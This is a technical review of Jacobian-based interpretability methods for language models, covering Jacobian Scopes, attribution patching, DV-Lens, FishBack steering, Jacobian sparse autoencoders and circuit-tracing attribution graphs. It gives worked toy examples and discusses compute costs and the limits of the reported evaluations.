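Random probes spread their backward passes over every output direction, which is useful when nobody knows which directions matter. Researchers often have a narrower question, such as which words in a prompt most affect the score of "Paris". That score is a single output direction, so one backward pass computes its derivatives exactly, apart from rounding error.

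Computing only the chosen output directions saves computation but misses effects along the others. The result can therefore be exact and still misleading if the researcher chose the wrong direction.

### One backward pass for every input token

Liu and colleagues developed a group of methods called Jacobian Scopes, which score how strongly each token in a prompt influences the next prediction. Let x_t be the input embedding of token t, the vector that enters the first layer. Let y be the final residual stream at the last position, after normalisation, and let J_t = ∂y/∂x_t. For an output direction v, the score is

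influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

The program runs the prompt once, computes the scalar vᵀy and backpropagates from it while holding v constant. This single backward pass gives a gradient at every input embedding, and the length of each gradient is that token's score. Computing the matrices J_t in full takes d_model backward passes.

On an RTX A4000, a small workstation GPU, one example took 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. At that speed, the 3,072 backward passes for a full Jacobian of Llama 3.2 3B would take about 83 seconds.

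The score equals the largest first-order change in vᵀy that a change of length 1 in the token's embedding can cause. A made-up model with two input tokens and two output coordinates shows how much depends on v:

| Direction v | Gradient at token 1 | Gradient at token 2 | Influence of tokens 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 5 and 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (6, 8) | 1 and 10 |

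Both passes are exact, but a researcher who runs only the first would conclude that token 1 matters most, which is the opposite of the conclusion from running only the second.

The influence score also has no sign, because it is a length. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B follows instructions about how to behave, and its score for the output "truthful" depends most on the input word "deceive". The influence score doesn't show whether "deceive" raises or lowers the output's score. To find out, a researcher has to multiply the gradient by a particular change in the embedding.

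Liu and colleagues differentiate with respect to input embeddings, so their scores combine the effects of every path through the network. The same backward pass also gives scores for intermediate activations at every layer.

### A token's score

The simplest of the three methods, Semantic Scope, sets v to the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, so vᵀy is that token's logit. Choosing v takes no computation.

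Liu and colleagues used it to look for political bias in Llama 3.2 1B. The most influential input was "Columbia" when the model described a person as "liberal" and "the South" when it described a person as "conservative". In a longer prompt that told a detective story, the method linked each suspect to the relevant clues. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the method finds a sensible word.

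A logit can also change without affecting the prediction. If every logit rises by 5, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. A researcher who cares about the target's probability can instead use

v = w_target − Σ pᵢwᵢ

where wᵢ is the unembedding row of token i and pᵢ is its probability. This gives the gradient of the target's log-probability, also in one backward pass.

### The whole distribution

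Some predictions have no single right token. A translator can often start a phrase in several ways, and explaining one arbitrarily chosen token would miss the others. Fisher Scope instead chooses the direction in which a small change to y most changes the whole output distribution.

Backpropagating from the KL divergence between the old and new distributions would not work. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and that is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The first useful term is quadratic. For a small change δ in y, the divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where

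F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

is called the Fisher information matrix. Fisher Scope sets v to u₁, the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue.

If only two tokens have any probability, p and 1 − p, the matrix simplifies to

F = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ

and u₁ points along the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows. In this case, the method finds the inputs that most affect the choice between the two tokens.

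Fisher Scope still needs only one backward pass, but finding u₁ takes extra computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, building F takes about 4.3 trillion operations, roughly twice as many as a forward pass over 128 tokens. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by F converges to u₁ without building the matrix, and each multiplication takes only about 2 billion operations.

Liu and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2 3B translating Dante's *Inferno*. The prediction "world" depended mainly on the Italian "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word English equivalent, the model's prediction was uncertain and depended on several Italian words. A score for one English token would have explained only one of the possible phrasings.

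Across 1,000 passages, the first direction accounted for only about 37% of the sum of F's eigenvalues on average, and the top ten for about 65%. Each added direction takes another backward pass, but going from one direction to 256 barely improved the method's ability to find important tokens. This is probably because the task only requires ranking tokens, and different directions often rank the same tokens highly.

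### Confidence

Temperature Scope measures influence on the length of y. The logits are Wy, so lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor and makes the prediction more confident. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top token a probability of 67%, and doubling them raises it to 87%. The gradient of ‖y‖ is ŷᵀJ_t, where ŷ is y divided by its length, so the method uses v = ŷ.

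If β is the length of y, H is the entropy of the output distribution and Wŷ stays fixed, then

dH/dβ = −β · Var(Wŷ)

with the variance taken over the output distribution. A longer y therefore always means lower entropy. The factor in front is the same for every input token, so ranking tokens by their effect on length also ranks them by this part of their effect on entropy.

Changing the input also changes the direction of y, which can make the prediction more or less confident, and the score omits this effect. The omission is more serious because of the final RMS normalisation, which gives every vector the same length before applying the learned gains. If all the gains were equal, the length of y could never change and every token would score zero. Temperature Scope therefore works only because the gains differ between coordinates, and it captures only part of what determines confidence.

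Liu and colleagues recommend it for predicting series of numbers, where the model's probabilities usually form a bell curve over nearby values. Doubling β while keeping the shape of the logits fixed then halves the variance. They gave Llama 3.2 a series from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the atmosphere whose patterns recur without repeating exactly. The most influential inputs were earlier stretches that resembled the end of the series. For Brownian motion, which is random, later numbers had more influence, although an early drop that resembled a recent one also had a noticeable influence.

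They also applied all three methods to the same Lorenz series, which directly tests whether the choice of direction changes the conclusion. It did:

- Temperature Scope highlighted the earlier patterns.
- Semantic Scope, aimed at the correct next value, "84", gave a different set of inputs. The model considered about 20 values plausible, so the score of one of them says little about the forecast as a whole.
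- Fisher Scope gave weaker scores to early numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because it also counts effects on tokens that aren't numbers.

They prefer the first result because it is easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't establish which method was right, because nobody knows which inputs the model used.

### Removing the tokens that score highest

A better test is to remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the prediction gets. Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of input embeddings with zeros and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. They used six models and two datasets: LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant context, and IWSLT2017, which contains German-to-English translations.

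They compared their methods with two older ones. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by its gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and takes the length of the result. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at 20 points between an all-zero input and the real one, so it takes about 20 times as much computation. The table gives three of the 12 combinations, with more negative scores being better:

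| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

All the methods did far better than chance, so the derivatives contain information about what happens when tokens are removed. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, on Gemma 3 4B.

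However, the improvement was often small, about 3% for Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA. The comparison also somewhat favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three new methods and the best of about two older ones on the same passages they used to test the difference.

The test results also depend on what replaces the embeddings. With padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations, including the one it had lost with zeros.

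Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use the correct token, yet they usually matched or beat Semantic Scope at finding the inputs that token depends on. Liu and colleagues think this is because the inputs that change the whole output distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on. It may also be because Semantic Scope explains the raw logit, while the test measures log-probability. Testing a version of Semantic Scope that uses the log-probability gradient would help separate the two explanations.

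### Attribution patching

Before Jacobian Scopes, researchers were already using one backward pass to replace many experiments. In activation patching, they run a model on two similar prompts, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and measure how a chosen number changes, such as the difference between two logits. Each copied activation requires a new forward pass. Patching the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at every layer and position of a 128-token prompt takes 4,096 passes. Patching every feed-forward neuron separately takes about 59 million.

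Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these results at once. If m is the chosen number, and h and h′ are the activations from the two runs, then

m(h′) − m(h) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∇m(h)

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Unlike an influence score, the result has a sign and refers to a particular change.

The change can be large, though, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes. In *AtP\** (2024), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two failures that result from this.

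The first occurs when attention is almost entirely on one token. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0, so the second gets a weight of about 0.00005. If a patch raises the second token's score by 20, the gradient predicts that its weight will rise by about 0.0009, but it rises to almost 1. AtP\* corrects this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched queries and keys, and uses the gradient only for the remaining steps.

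The second failure occurs when two effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation has a direct effect of 2.0 and an estimated effect of −1.9 through a later layer, so the estimated total is 0.1. If the indirect effect is really −1.5, the true total is 0.5, five times the estimate. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This makes the method less likely to miss an important component, but it takes 32 backward passes for Llama-3.1-8B instead of one.

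The more recent token-removal test above found good results for Input × Gradient, a method closely related to attribution patching, but these results don't show that attribution patching would have done equally well. Replacing an embedding x with zeros is a patch with h′ − h = −x, so attribution patching would multiply −x by the gradient coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. Input × Gradient instead takes the length of the vector of products. With x = (1, 1) and a gradient of (3, −3), attribution patching gives 0 and Input × Gradient gives about 4.2.

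### A fixed set of concepts

A researcher with several related questions can compute several output directions and reuse them. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, use averaged Jacobians to study a model's weights. Each column of a weight matrix is a vector that the model adds to its computation in proportion to one activation. To find which columns promote a concept, they first average the unembedding rows of the concept's tokens, giving u_c. They then subtract the average for the other concepts:

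s_c = u_c − average of the other concepts' u vectors

Subtracting the others removes what the concepts have in common, so the direction for "red" depends on whether the other concepts are colours or days of the week.

The averaged Jacobian J̄ maps small changes in a module's output to changes in the final normalised vector. Multiplying its transpose by the concept vector s_c gives J̄ᵀs_c, a vector in the module's output space. The inner product of J̄ᵀs_c with a column of the module's output weight matrix is that column's average first-order effect on the concept. J̄ᵀs_c needs to be computed only once to score every column, and the matrix has 14,336 columns in a feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B.

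The vectors s_c always add up to zero, so with three concepts, the third vector is minus the sum of the other two, and its product needs no extra computation. In general, the vectors for C concepts span at most C − 1 dimensions.

Cui and colleagues estimate the averaged Jacobian once for each module and apply it to whole weight matrices. But someone who needs only the concepts can skip the matrix. Suppose 51 concepts span 50 dimensions, and the columns of B are 50 perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. The program computes P = J̄ᵀB with one backward pass per column on each prompt. Any concept in the space can be written as s = Ba, where a is a list of 50 numbers, so

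J̄ᵀs = J̄ᵀBa = Pa

and the last step is a small multiplication that doesn't involve the network. For a d_model of 4,096, with effects summed over target positions:

| | 50 chosen directions | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes per prompt | 50 | 4,096 |
| Backward passes for 1,000 prompts | 50,000 | 4.1 million |
| Storage per layer | 0.8 MB | 67 MB |

The restricted fit takes about 82 times fewer passes. A researcher could use the saved passes to run 82 times as many prompts, which would reduce the sampling error by a factor of about nine.

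The saved products cannot be used to answer questions about a concept outside the space. If s = Ba + e, where e is perpendicular to all 50 directions, then Pa leaves out J̄ᵀe. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 1.2% of its squared length in a given 50-dimensional space. A new concept related to the old ones would probably have more, but the researcher should measure the overlap before relying on the result. Measuring it requires only B and the unembedding matrix, so it takes no backward passes.

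Cui and colleagues compared their full-vocabulary readouts with the logit changes measured after small changes along weight columns. Across 720 cases from nine models, the readouts gave the correct sign for 98.0% of the logits. But only 40.7% of the tokens in the readouts' lists of the 32 largest rises and 32 largest falls were also in the corresponding measured lists. This overlap increased from 21.4% at the earliest layers tested to 67.2% at the latest.

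The sign test may be easier to pass than it looks. If three logits rise by 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, predicting a rise for all three gives perfect agreement, although only the small differences between these increases affect the probabilities. The overlap in the top tokens is more informative about which words a weight promotes.

They also edited weights to change models' answers to factual questions. When they removed a concept's direction from 5% of the columns in each type of module, 61 of 66 eligible answers changed as intended. Adding a target concept succeeded in at most 28 of 66 cases, and replacing one concept with another in at most 23. Removal is the easiest of the three because general damage to the model can also stop it from giving the right answer.

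Another of their results is weaker evidence that the Jacobian helps. They grouped weight columns with similar readouts and measured how much the original weights varied within each group. Across 48 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.904 with benchmark performance. Grouping the raw weights, without the Jacobian, gave 0.800. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.023 to 0.311, so the Jacobian may not have improved the correlation.

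### From one activation change to every output

To find how one activation change v affects every output, a researcher computes the JVP Jv. Multiplying Jv by W gives the first-order change in all 128,256 logits of Llama-3.1-8B.

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) can also show how much a restricted set of output directions misses. Suppose a change v in an activation moves the output by Jv = (3, 4), and a researcher tracks only the first coordinate. That coordinate contains 9/25, or 36%, of the squared change. One JVP measures this share for a given v, even when the full Jacobian would take thousands of passes.

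*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* computes JVPs with the double-backward trick. For the toy function from the start of the report, a backward pass with output weights u₁ and u₂ gives (3u₁, 2u₁ + u₂, 2u₂). The inner product of this vector with v = (1, 1, 0) is 5u₁ + u₂. Differentiating that with respect to u₁ and u₂ gives (5, 1), which is Jv.

The double-backward trick doesn't work with the fast, fused attention routines, which process attention in blocks and never store the full table of attention weights. It requires the ordinary routines, which do store the table. In Llama-3.1-8B, with weights stored as 16-bit numbers, the attention tables for all layers take about 34 megabytes for a 128-token prompt and about 137 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. The trick is therefore practical for short factual prompts but hard to use on long documents.

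*FishBack* keeps the fused routines by estimating Jv with finite differences, taking a step of ε = 0.0001 in each direction along v. Using both steps cancels the largest part of the error of a single step. For example, the slope of f(h) = h³ at h = 2 is 12. Steps of 0.1 in both directions give an estimate of 12.01, while a single step forward gives 12.61.

A smaller ε reduces this error but increases rounding error. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so a change of 0.0001 is preserved. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, they are about 0.004 apart, and the same change would be lost to rounding. *FishBack* reports that its products are reproducible to machine precision, but reproducibility is a weak check on accuracy because the same rounding errors can occur every time. Comparing a few products with results from the double-backward method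 on a short prompt would test their accuracy.

### Steering with a thousand tokens

*FishBack* uses these products to steer a model towards a concept, such as the past tense, while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. To second order, changing an activation by δ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ. If G is invertible and q is the gradient of the concept's score, the change that raises the score by a given amount with the least KL divergence points along G⁻¹q.

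Suppose changes along the first coordinate disturb the output 100 times as much as changes along the second, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and q = (1, 1). Measure the disturbance from a change δ as ½δᵀGδ. Raising the score by 1 along q takes a change of (0.5, 0.5), which disturbs the output by about 12.6. Raising it by the same amount along G⁻¹q takes a change of about (0.01, 0.99), which disturbs the output by about 0.5.

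For the 8-billion-parameter models, *FishBack* approximates G by its 50 strongest directions, without building G itself. It does this by multiplying G by 140 vectors, some of them random, which takes 280 partial forward passes and 140 partial backward passes, compared with 4,096 passes for the Jacobian. It then reuses the Jacobian information for 30 steering steps. Recomputing this information at each step took about 30 times as much computation and, according to *FishBack*, gave less accurate results.

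For these models, the method also restricts F to the 1,000 most likely next tokens, which reduces the unembedding rows it needs from 2.1 gigabytes to 16 megabytes, stored as 32-bit numbers. This saves little computation, because multiplying by the complete F takes only about 2 billion operations, compared with trillions for a pass through the network. The restriction saves backward passes only when a researcher wants a separate gradient for each token. In that case, 1,000 tokens take 1,000 passes, about a quarter of the 4,096 needed to cover the whole vocabulary through the final residual stream.

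Each token's contribution to F is weighted by its probability, so the 1,000 most likely tokens usually account for nearly all of F. *FishBack* reports that the spectrum of G stays stable when this number changes, but it gives no figures. Its test prompts also make the truncation look safer than it might be elsewhere, because it used only prompts whose three most likely next tokens were all forms of the relevant verbs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. A story with hundreds of plausible next words would be a harder test. The truncation also misses effects on very unlikely tokens, such as a rare but dangerous answer that steering might make more likely.

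The choice of 50 directions has a similar problem. *FishBack* justifies it by noting that G's effective rank is much lower, with medians between 3 and 6 in the two larger models. But it measured those ranks within the 50 directions it had kept, so they could not have exceeded 50. In GPT-2 Small, where it computed G directly, the median reached 131 at layer 11. The steering direction also depends on the inverse of G, which gives the most weight to the directions that affect the output least, and a low-rank approximation drops those first.

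Even so, the approximation was good enough to improve steering. *FishBack* compared its method with a version that moves along q and ignores G, when both shifted the concept equally far. At early and middle layers, the version that ignores G disturbed unrelated predictions a median of 1.79 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The advantage mostly disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the models, where only 1 of 18 comparisons with other methods was significant in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen.

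## Restricting the Jacobian to active features

Nearly every coordinate of an activation vector is non-zero, so leaving some out usually loses information. Researchers can instead rewrite the activation as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any one token. The Jacobian between two such lists has far more entries than the Jacobian between two activation vectors, but most of them are exactly zero and need no computation.

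A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this rewriting. Its encoder gives every feature a score, and in the version used here, a step called TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation x from the features that remain:

s = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the vector for one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of k feature vectors plus a constant. An activation with 1,000 coordinates might have 32,000 possible features, of which 32 are active. Many features correspond to something a person can name, which is rarely true of single neurons. The reconstruction is never perfect, and x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture.

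### One feed-forward network between two autoencoders

An SAE shows which features an activation contains, but not how the model computes one set of features from another. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs together, one on the input of a feed-forward network and one on its output. They penalized the size of the entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of features, so that each output feature would depend strongly on only a few input features.

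The penalty requires a Jacobian for every token in every training batch. With 1,000 tokens and 32,000 features on each side, that is

1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 trillion entries

or about 4 terabytes of 32-bit numbers. With 32 active features on each side, only a 32-by-32 block can be non-zero for each token. The batch then has about 1 million entries, which take up 4 megabytes.

The Jacobian entries for inactive outputs are zero because the second SAE sets every feature outside its top k to zero, and a small enough change in the input leaves those features at zero.

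The derivatives for inactive inputs are zero because Farnik and colleagues apply TopK to the input features again before decoding them. This doesn't change the features, since only k of them are non-zero, but it does change the derivative. Suppose k is 2 and the input features are (5, 3, 0, 0). If the third feature rises to 0.1, TopK still keeps the 5 and the 3, so the output stays the same and the derivative is zero. Without the extra TopK, the decoder would add 0.1 times the third feature's vector, and the output could change. Farnik and colleagues justify the extra step by noting that the encoder could never produce an input with more than k active features.

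These zeros hold only for small changes. If the third feature rose to 4, it would displace the 3 and become active.

### The formula for the active block

Ordinary reverse mode would still need k backward passes to fill the block, one for each active output feature. For the feed-forward networks in GPT-2-style models, Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that gives the whole block at once:

J_active = (W_y W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ W_x)

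W₁ and W₂ are the network's two weight matrices, z contains the values entering its hidden neurons, and φ′(z) contains the slope of the activation function at each neuron. W_x contains the decoder columns of the k active input features, and W_y contains the encoder rows of the k active output features.

In a toy network with two hidden neurons, let W_y W₂ have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let W₁ W_x have rows (2, 0) and (1, 4), and let the slopes be 1 and 0.5. The slopes scale the rows of the second matrix to (2, 0) and (0.5, 2). Multiplying by the first matrix gives

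| | Input feature A | Input feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Output feature C | 3 | 4 |
| Output feature D | 0.5 | 2 |

If each SAE had ten features, the full Jacobian would have 100 entries, and the other 96 would be zero.

The formula doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic much, if at all. For a network with 1,000 inputs and outputs and 4,000 hidden neurons, it takes about 260 million multiplications per token, about as many as 32 backward passes through the same network. But a GPU can evaluate the formula as a few large matrix products. The formula also simplifies training, which has to differentiate the penalty. Because the penalty is made of derivatives, automatic differentiation without the formula would have to differentiate through its own backward passes.

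Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open model, with 100 million tokens on an RTX 3090. Averaged over ten runs each, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Training two ordinary SAEs separately would therefore take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds roughly 9% to the training time.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

The training loss is

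L = error of x̂ + error of ŷ + (λ/k²) · Σ|J_ij|

where x̂ and ŷ are the two reconstructions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the active block has k² entries, the last term is λ times their average size. The decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving every output feature and doubling its decoder vector, without simplifying anything.

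Inside the active block, the penalty makes entries small but not exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01. They found far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs, but reconstruction was slightly worse. The best compromise was a λ of about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m. In Pythia-160m, all their quality measures worsened when λ rose above 1, almost entirely because of the output SAE. In an automatic test, the features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

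They also trained SAEs on models whose weights they had randomized. The Jacobians were much less sparse in these models, and the penalty helped less. This suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned in training, and isn't produced by the SAEs alone.

A small derivative doesn't guarantee a small effect, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger changes. They subtracted 1 from an input feature (the median active value was 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. In Pythia-410m, the size of the change nearly matched the Jacobian's prediction for 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features. In a similar test on Pythia-70m, about 2% of pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change, typically because the output feature switched on or off.

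This is good evidence for the entries inside the active block. It is weaker evidence for the entries outside it, because the tested pairs were all initially active. A large change could also switch on an inactive feature, and the restricted Jacobian has no entry for that feature.

### Adding layer normalisation

The formula covers only the feed-forward network. In a transformer, a normalisation step comes before the network and a residual connection goes around it. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tried to include both, and found that layer normalisation makes the formula require much more computation.

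Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on every input. For example, it turns (0, 0, 3) into about (−0.7, −0.7, 1.4). If the first input rises to 3, the result is about (0.7, −1.4, 0.7), so the second output changes even though its own input is still 0.

The derivative of this step is a full square matrix that sits between W₁ and W_x in the formula and differs for every token. With 1,000 coordinates and 1,000 tokens, storing these matrices takes 1 billion entries, about a thousand times as many as the active blocks.

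Fillingham and colleagues avoided this by replacing layer normalisation with DynamicTanh, which applies a tanh function to each coordinate separately, so its derivative is a single number per coordinate. They had to fine-tune their model after the replacement, which is easy with 216,000 parameters but much less attractive for a large model. The resulting Jacobian also describes the altered model, not the original.

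It should be possible to keep layer normalisation without storing the matrix. If x̃ is the normalised vector before any learned gain, m is its number of coordinates and σ is the standard deviation, then the derivative multiplied by a vector v is

(v − mean(v) − x̃ · (x̃ᵀv)/m) / σ

with the learned gain applied afterwards. A program could apply this to each of the 32 active decoder vectors in a few thousand operations. The large matrix is therefore a problem for the particular way of arranging the calculation, and not an unavoidable cost of normalisation.

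SCALAR is also a benchmark for whether sparse connections are useful. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by importance, removes the least important ones in steps, and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. A low total score means a few connections are enough to keep the output close to the original.

Fillingham and colleagues found that Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs when they summed the scores across the toy model's four feed-forward layers, but the results varied a lot between layers. The score improved by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers and worsened by 14.1% in the last. It also worsened in the first layer, rising about sevenfold from a very low value, probably because the penalty was badly tuned there. A smaller Jacobian penalty therefore doesn't reliably produce connections that can be cut without harm.

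Jacobian SAEs also did not train well across complete transformer blocks, which include attention. Researchers have used a different kind of sparse network for circuits that run through a whole model.

### Making the effects between features linear

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs, which show how features in many layers contribute to a model's prediction on one prompt. The nodes are active features, input tokens, output logits and error terms. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

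Ameisen and colleagues took their features from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to produce a feed-forward network's output from the network's input, so it can replace the network. They mainly used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the feed-forward networks at that layer and all later ones.

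Three parts of a transformer normally prevent the effect of one feature on another from being linear. Ameisen and colleagues deal with each of them:

- **Feed-forward networks.** The transcoder features replace them, and the backward pass stops at their outputs.
- **Attention patterns.** The weights that each head gives to earlier positions stay at their values for the prompt, as in the frozen variant of the J-lens.
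- **Normalisation.** The number by which each vector is divided also stays at its value for the prompt.

With these values fixed, the computation between one feature and the next consists only of additions and multiplications by constants, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect. The rewritten model also adds a constant error term for any output the transcoder fails to reproduce, so it gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt.

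For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J* e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s,ℓ is the vector s adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector t uses to read the residual stream. J* is the frozen Jacobian from layer ℓ to the point where t reads, transposed so that it carries e_t backwards. The sum runs over the layers where s writes before t reads.

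Because the system is linear, the incoming edges add up to the target's value before its activation function. Here is a made-up target with four sources:

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Input token | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error term | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **0.8** |

The exact shares of the value apply to a simplified model, in which a feature cannot change where attention goes.

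### One backward pass for each target

To find all of a target's incoming edges, the program starts a backward pass with the target's reading vector e_t. At each earlier layer and position, it takes the inner product of the gradient with the vector that each active feature adds there, then multiplies the result by that feature's activation. It repeats this for every target feature and output logit.

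The number of passes therefore depends on the number of active features, not the total. Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. A 128-token prompt has 1.28 billion possible feature nodes, of which about 11,000 are active.

Each pass also takes less arithmetic than a normal backward pass, because it skips the feed-forward networks and the calculation of attention weights. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a pass would use about a tenth of the parameters in each layer.

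Even so, the computation grows quickly with the length of the prompt. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note that the number of active features grows linearly with the input length, so the table of edges between them grows with its square. If 100 features are active per token, a 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 feature nodes, and the table takes about 40 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. Limiting the graph to 7,500 feature nodes reduces the feature part of the table to about 225 megabytes.

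The library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already have a combined probability of 95%. Version 0.5.0 on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which distributes the software as a Python package, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of output logits | 10 |
| Combined probability of those logits | 0.95 |
| Maximum number of feature nodes | 7,500 |
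| Backward passes run together | 256 |
| Influence kept when pruning nodes | 0.8 |
| Influence kept when pruning edges | 0.98 |

That package comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the library, so its defaults may not match every version. The paper by Hanna and colleagues confirms the two logit settings and describes a limit on nodes, but gives no default for that limit. Its example code keeps 95% of the edge influence, while Ameisen and colleagues keep about 98%.

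With a batch size of 256, attributing from 7,500 features takes about 30 batched passes. Neither paper reports how long a graph takes, although Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because of the compute required. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models, and more memory allows faster attribution.

Training the transcoders takes far more computation than building a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. That is roughly 800 times the operations needed to fit a J-lens to Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 prompts. Someone studying a model with published transcoders can skip this training, and Hanna and colleagues list sets for models of up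 to 14 billion parameters.

### Choosing which nodes to compute

When a prompt has more active features than the limit allows, the program has to find the important ones before computing the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues work backwards from the logits. They compute the logits' incoming edges, pick the features with the most influence, compute those features' incoming edges, and repeat until they reach the limit.

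Influence includes indirect paths. Let A now be the table of edges, with every value made positive and the incoming edges of each node scaled to add up to 1. The influence along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one feature supplies 80% of a logit's input, and a second supplies half of the first one's input, the second has a 40% influence on the logit through that path. With absolute values, effects of +5 and −5 on the same target both count as strong, even though they cancel.

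Pruning uses the same measure, but only after the program has computed the nodes and edges. Removing some of them makes the graph easier to read but saves no backward passes. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

For one prompt about an acronym, they report how the size of the graph depends on the share of influence kept. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens in the graph, as opposed to error terms and removed nodes:

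| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Entries that are zero and entries that are small

Leaving out inactive features introduces no error. In a Jacobian SAE, their derivatives are zero. In an attribution graph, a source with zero activation has an edge weight of zero, whatever its effect per unit of activation would be. Including these entries would take more memory without changing any sum.

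The limits on logits and feature nodes are heuristics. They drop entries that are probably small, but many small entries can add up. If a target receives one contribution of 1 and a hundred contributions of 0.01, dropping everything below 0.05 removes half of its input.

Working backwards from the logits can also underestimate a feature's influence, because the program doesn't count influence that passes through nodes it hasn't explored. Suppose one early feature supplies all the input to 100 later features, and each of those has 0.5% of the influence on the logit. The early feature has an influence of 50%, but if the program reaches its limit before exploring any of the 100 later features, it estimates that influence as zero.

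Researchers can check a heuristic cut by raising the limit and seeing whether the main paths change. Ameisen and colleagues also treat unexplored nodes as errors, so a large share of error can mean the search stopped too soon. The zero entries don't need either check.

Freezing attention removes effects that may be large. Raising the node limit won't restore them, because the program differentiates a function that no longer includes them.

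### Errors in the replacement

The edges are exact for the rewritten model, which only approximates the original. In Anthropic's largest transcoders, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without the error terms, the rewritten 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so it was harder than average text.

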